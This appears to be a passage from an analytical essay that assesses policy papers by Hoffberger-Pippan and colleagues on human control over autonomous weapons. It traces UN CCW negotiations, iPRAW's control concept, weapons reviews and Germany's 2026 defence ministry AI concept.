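The gap is narrower in the briefing's discussion of lost connections. Jamming can cut the link to a drone on its final approach, and the drone then flies on alone. The researchers report demands that such a weapon attack only a specific target identified beforehand, within a very small area and a very short time, and then deactivate itself or return to base. On the view they describe, a weapon could conceivably be used without continuous supervision if events in the area are predictable enough and people can establish in advance, with sufficient probability, that the attack will comply with the law.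 That last condition amounts to human control in abstracto, exercised before launch.

Marxsen, writing on 17 November, is more cautious about what the law has settled. He considers the fundamental questions raised by AI in weapons unresolved and wants Germany to press for international regulation. He also thinks human control still needs defining, which fits Hoffberger-Pippan's distinction quite well, because a requirement can exist while its content is unclear. But his article does not directly support her thesis, since a lawyer may also call for regulation because he doubts that current law is sufficient.

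The German government told parliament that armed unmanned systems are subject to the same international and constitutional requirements as other weapons, according to the Bundestag's summary, *Vorgaben beim Einsatz bewaffneter unbemannter Systeme* (2026). Eckert (2026) reported in September, in *Autonome Waffen*, that the government also considers the use of weapons without human involvement possible in principle. These statements are compatible with Hoffberger-Pippan's thesis only if "without human involvement" describes the moment of attack and a commander has already judged that particular attack and set its limits.

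## Policy papers on the UN talks and Germany's position

Hoffberger-Pippan co-wrote two SWP papers and a blog post on what an officer should do in practice if the law requires some human control over an autonomous weapon, such as how large an area to give it and whether to stay at the screen. The texts do not show who contributed which argument.

### Agreement in principle, 2021

In April 2021 Dahlmann and colleagues examined why the talks in Geneva had stalled. States had discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014 and in the GGE since 2017. Most accepted the principle of human control but disagreed on how to put it into practice. In 2019 they had adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles, affirming that the interaction between people and machines is essential. Each government could read its own policy into that phrase. Germany and seven other states wanted developers to prepare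 for human control while designing a weapon. Russia also called human control indispensable, but wanted each state to decide what that control involved. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, wanted a legal duty of human control together with a ban on LAWS.

A ban like the one on cluster munitions would be hard to write, because autonomy is a function that engineers can build into a drone, a ship or a network of sensors. The three authors therefore wanted rules for how armed forces make decisions. They warned that human control can disappear gradually. If one program filters the sensor data and another ranks the targets, each may be harmless on its own, but the officer who approves the attack may have little left to decide.

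They saw three courses for Germany. It could promote a binding treaty outside the CCW, without the United States, Russia and probably China, but would then lose a chance to slow the arms race among them. It could accept the deadlock, but they rejected this because Germany needs a common standard with its partners, for example to build the Future Combat Air System with France and Spain. They leaned towards the third course, non-binding documents and more detailed principles, which the major powers might accept. This was realistic about those powers, but a government can ignore a non-binding document without breaking the law.

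### iPRAW's concept in a city and under water

Both SWP papers rely on iPRAW's concept of human control, which the panel set out in 2019. Under this concept, at least one person must understand the situation and have an option to intervene. Engineers must make both possible when they build the weapon ("control by design"), and its operators must be able to do both when they use it ("control in use"). For example, a video link and a stop button would provide control by design, but they would give little control in use if one operator had to watch forty drones at once.

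How closely people must supervise a weapon depends on its permitted targets, how long the attack lasts and the surroundings. In a 2019 example, iPRAW thought a suitable design and continued supervision could be enough for a weapon that intercepts munitions. If a weapon also fires back at the source of the attack, a person must first understand the situation there and make a legal judgement.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler suggest that rules for autonomous weapons used in a city could require a person to monitor the weapon and intervene if necessary. A street that was empty at launch may be full of people ten minutes later, so the operator needs up-to-date information and a way to call off the attack. They consider human intervention less relevant for an autonomous submarine, presumably because it meets fewer civilians. Radio signals also barely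 penetrate seawater, which makes it difficult to maintain a constant link. The navy would have to exercise most of its control before departure, by limiting the patrol area, the length of the mission and the kinds of vessel the submarine may attack.

This is sensible, but it exposes a weakness in the concept. iPRAW's definition requires "options of intervention during attack", and nobody can intervene when a submarine is out of contact. Either the submarine fails the test or intervention is not a minimum requirement. Dahlmann and colleagues seem to accept that intervention is not required. They think MANTIS, a German gun system for short-range air defence, is under sufficient human control in many settings even when it operates without human intervention. A government that wants more autonomy could use the same reasoning for other weapons on land.

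### Disputes in the GGE in 2022

When the second SWP paper appeared in July 2022, most states in the GGE supported the ICRC's broad definition of AWS. China wanted a definition that covered only weapons that can change or expand their own strategic mission. France, with German support, wanted to ban "fully autonomous" lethal weapons, which could also modify their mission, and to regulate "partially autonomous" ones, which select and attack targets within limits that people set.

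Hoffberger-Pippan and her colleagues doubted that China really wanted regulation, because its definition was so narrow. But the ban proposed by France and Germany is similarly narrow, since few commanders would want a weapon that rewrites its own mission. The proposal's value therefore depends on the rules for partially autonomous weapons, and Hoffberger-Pippan and her colleagues were right to ask Germany to spell these out.

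Delegates also argued over whether to use the word "control" or "judgment". The United States preferred "judgment" because it wanted to control a weapon's effects and took "control" to mean direct manual intervention in the weapon. Supporters of human control wanted control over the weapon as well. A missile that reliably hits the intended ship might be acceptable under the American view even if nobody can recall it. The authors advised Germany to adopt the ICRC's phrase "human control and judgement", which Washington might find easier to accept.

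States later moved towards similar wording. The group's draft text of December 2025, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), contains the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Several delegations had already noted growing convergence around it in their *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). Hoffberger-Pippan and her co-authors had identified a workable compromise, but they took it from the ICRC, and the similarity does not show that negotiators followed their advice. Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), still objected that the draft did not clearly prohibit weapons without such control, and wanted the group to restore a requirement that weapons' effects be adequately predictable and explainable.

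The 2022 paper objects that France and Germany spoke only of "lethal" systems, although non-lethal weapons can also cause great suffering and the line between the two is hard to draw. A drone that picks out people by itself and fires rubber bullets at them could escape the rules because its maker did not intend it to kill. The objection fits Hoffberger-Pippan's earlier research. In 2026 the chair of the GGE removed text defining "lethal" from the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The draft still used the name LAWS, so the removal did not settle whether the rules should cover less-lethal weapons.

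The three authors urged Germany to stay open to new technology and to take account of its military benefits, including speed, precision and the protection of German soldiers. They did not want a general ban on autonomy. They wrote five months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when Germany had just approved a €100 billion fund for its armed forces. They offered no evidence that AWS deliver these benefits in combat, so their argument supports keeping the option open but gives little support for any particular weapon.

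### NATO, the EU and the General Assembly

Russia had used the GGE's March 2022 session to justify its invasion of Ukraine, and it opposed new international law on AWS. Since the group decides by consensus, Hoffberger-Pippan and her co-authors looked for other places to continue the debate.

NATO could bring the allies' positions closer together before they negotiated elsewhere. It had adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, but these offered little guidance on how people and machines should share decisions. A NATO research group was studying "meaningful human control", a term the United States rejects. NATO has no mandate to regulate AWS, and talks there would leave out most of the world.

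The EU had more direct means, as its defence fund already did not finance lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over strikes against people. If the member states agreed on a common position, other countries might adopt their standard, as had happened in cybersecurity. But the members still disagreed, and some were jointly developing unmanned ground and anti-submarine systems whose degree of autonomy was unclear from public information.

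A majority in the UN General Assembly can pass a resolution over the objections of individual states, but the resolution does not bind them. The authors thought a resolution would need broad support to have political weight, and warned that China might not vote for a text that Russia opposed. They were less accurate in writing that the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, normally adopts resolutions unanimously, so that dissenting states could block a decision. In November 2023 the committee approved the first resolution on LAWS by a vote, with Russia against and China abstaining.

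CAIML's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), an announcement from TU Wien's centre for AI, gives the vote as 164 states in favour of the resolution, which was the committee's count. The full General Assembly adopted the resolution in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The warning about China proved correct, but Russian opposition did not stop the resolution.

The announcement was for an online panel in June 2024 at which Hoffberger-Pippan and the Austrian diplomat Andreas Bilgeri discussed ways to regulate AWS, including through the General Assembly and the Human Rights Council. According to the announcement, Russia is mainly to blame for the lack of progress in Geneva, but the text is unsigned and doesn't establish what she argued. Two months earlier, she had spoken at the Austrian foreign ministry about what autonomy in weapons is and the technical, legal and ethical problems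 it causes, according to the programme in CAIML's *Ethics of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024). The ministry held that event as a warm-up for its international conference on AWS later that month.

### The forecast of failure

In their 2022 paper, Hoffberger-Pippan and her co-authors thought it "very likely" that the GGE "will be declared a failure" after its July meeting. That did not happen, and the group continued in 2023 and then received its mandate for 2024 to 2026. In November 2024, Germany (2024) still called it the key international forum for these questions.

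After a night of negotiation, all 128 CCW states accepted the group's September 2026 report, which is not binding. Fersen (2026), in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, reports that the United States and Russia pressed for softer wording until the end. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign Stop Killer Robots, said that the final hours had considerably diluted three years of work. The definition of an autonomous weapon and the protections for civilians were among the parts weakened.

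At the review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but that majority was not enough under a consensus rule. The experts who draft the new text are also to recommend whether it should be binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

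The forecast was therefore wrong about what would happen to the group but largely right about the obstacle. In the more cautious 2021 paper, Dahlmann and colleagues wrote only that a new protocol seemed rather unlikely because the United States and Russia opposed it. The Bundestag researchers made the same prediction in almost the same words shortly before the November conference.

Policy analysis of this kind can show what governments say they want and where their positions conflict. SWP has colleagues review and fact-check such papers before publication. But neither the analysis nor the review could show when delegates would give up, and diplomats can nearly always extend a mandate when the alternative is to admit failure. They also have a reason to keep extending it, because the CCW includes all the major military powers, unlike some other weapons treaties, as the Dutch delegation to the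 disarmament talks pointed out in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. A treaty without those powers could come sooner but would not bind the states with the largest arsenals.

### Companies and weapons reviews

In *Taming the Lions*, an April 2023 post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, Hoffberger-Pippan and Vanessa Vohs criticised the GGE for paying too little attention to the companies that design much of the technology. Despite PRIF's double listing, the post is a joint work. It includes both women's biographies and uses "we" for its proposals, and the blog also lists it on Vohs's author page.

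In the post, Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs consider what would happen to companies if states agreed on non-binding standards, a treaty, or nothing, leaving industry to regulate itself. They also discuss weapons reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it. A company that develops an AWS without government money might escape the early stages of review, and could then export the weapon to a country that does not examine it properly. Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs wanted states to close this gap by reading the review duty together with export controls and their general duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law.

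They also argued that a review has to cover the algorithm as well as the finished weapon, because the firm that wrote the software knows best where it might fail. In support, they cited the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, which counts software for cyberattacks as a means of warfare. The analogy is reasonable, but the manual does not bind states and was written about cyberattacks.

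Software that keeps learning may behave differently a year after its review. The two authors therefore proposed mandatory checks after deployment, in which states would consult the companies that supplied the algorithms. States would need a full new review only if an algorithm had changed substantially. The checks are a practical way to catch changes that a single approval before use would miss, although someone would still have to decide which changes are substantial.

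They were open to a binding treaty but expected it to have drawbacks. If the major military powers did not join, companies would face different rules depending on where they were based, which could distort the market. They thought this should not stop supporters of a treaty, but wanted those supporters to keep cooperating with states that preferred non-binding rules.

Their case for self-regulation is weaker. They hoped that firms would adapt NATO's AI principles and share more data with the armed forces that buy their weapons. A firm under commercial pressure could abandon such a promise, and the post proposes no penalty for doing so. But its underlying complaint is sound. GIGA also found that the debate concentrates on how armed forces use AWS and neglects how companies design, make and sell them.

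### Germany's position since the 2022 paper

In 2022 Germany had no national position on AWS beyond a promise to work to outlaw lethal systems completely outside human control. Hoffberger-Pippan and her co-authors suspected that differences between the Foreign Office and the defence ministry were one reason. They wanted the ministries' joint position to give specific guidance for different settings.

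The defence ministry's concept for the use of AI, which took effect in April 2026, follows part of this advice. Fersen quotes its statement that human control does not equal human interaction, and that people may be less involved in air combat or at sea than in urban areas. This resembles the 2022 contrast between the city and the submarine. The ministry also agreed its definition of LAWS with the Foreign Office.

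That definition goes against the paper's advice on "lethal" weapons. It covers only systems designed primarily to use lethal force against people, without any human influence or control, and able to learn from their own actions. Fersen, who opposes any role for machines in the decision to use force, asks which existing or planned device would meet all these conditions. The question is fair because the government wants to ban only fully autonomous systems beyond human control.

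Eckert sees the concept as a looser reading of human control than the one the government gave parliament in 2020, when it said a person must decide on, control and take responsibility for the use of a weapon. The change is smaller than it seems from this comparison. Dahlmann and colleagues reported in 2021 that Germany's delegation in Geneva already considered constant physical control unnecessary, provided the operator knew enough about the weapon and the target's surroundings. In a later submission to the UN, Germany described a "framework of human control" that sets boundaries for the algorithm and includes "an element of judgment".

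The concept's requirements still fall short of iPRAW's. According to Fersen, Germany and France consider human judgement sufficient if people understand the system, approve its rules of engagement, review its legality and set its mission, target types, duration and area. These conditions can ensure understanding before an attack but do not include an option to intervene once it has begun.

The difference is small for the Bundeswehr's current loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target, as long as the connection holds. Wiegold reports that software automates much of the process, but a person monitors the choice of target and confirms the steps. Based on the Bundestag briefing's conditions for weapons that lose their connection, Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University Munich concludes that these munitions pose no control problem if soldiers use them correctly. Sauer and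 Vohs welcomed the ministry's concept in a July 2026 article. Vohs had co-written the 2022 paper, but her approval does not show what Hoffberger-Pippan thinks of the new rules.

The ministry gave Eckert two examples of what a weapon might do without further human interaction. One is a ship's defence system that fights off incoming missiles, drones or attack boats after a person has released it. This system fits iPRAW's concept fairly well if the crew keeps watching and can switch it off. The other is suppressive fire against enemy positions to rescue isolated soldiers. On land, civilians may be sheltering near those positions, and the soldiers may move. Under the standard the 2022 paper suggested for cities, someone would have to watch and be able to stop the firing. However, the ministry would not say which decisions in an attack a person must always make.
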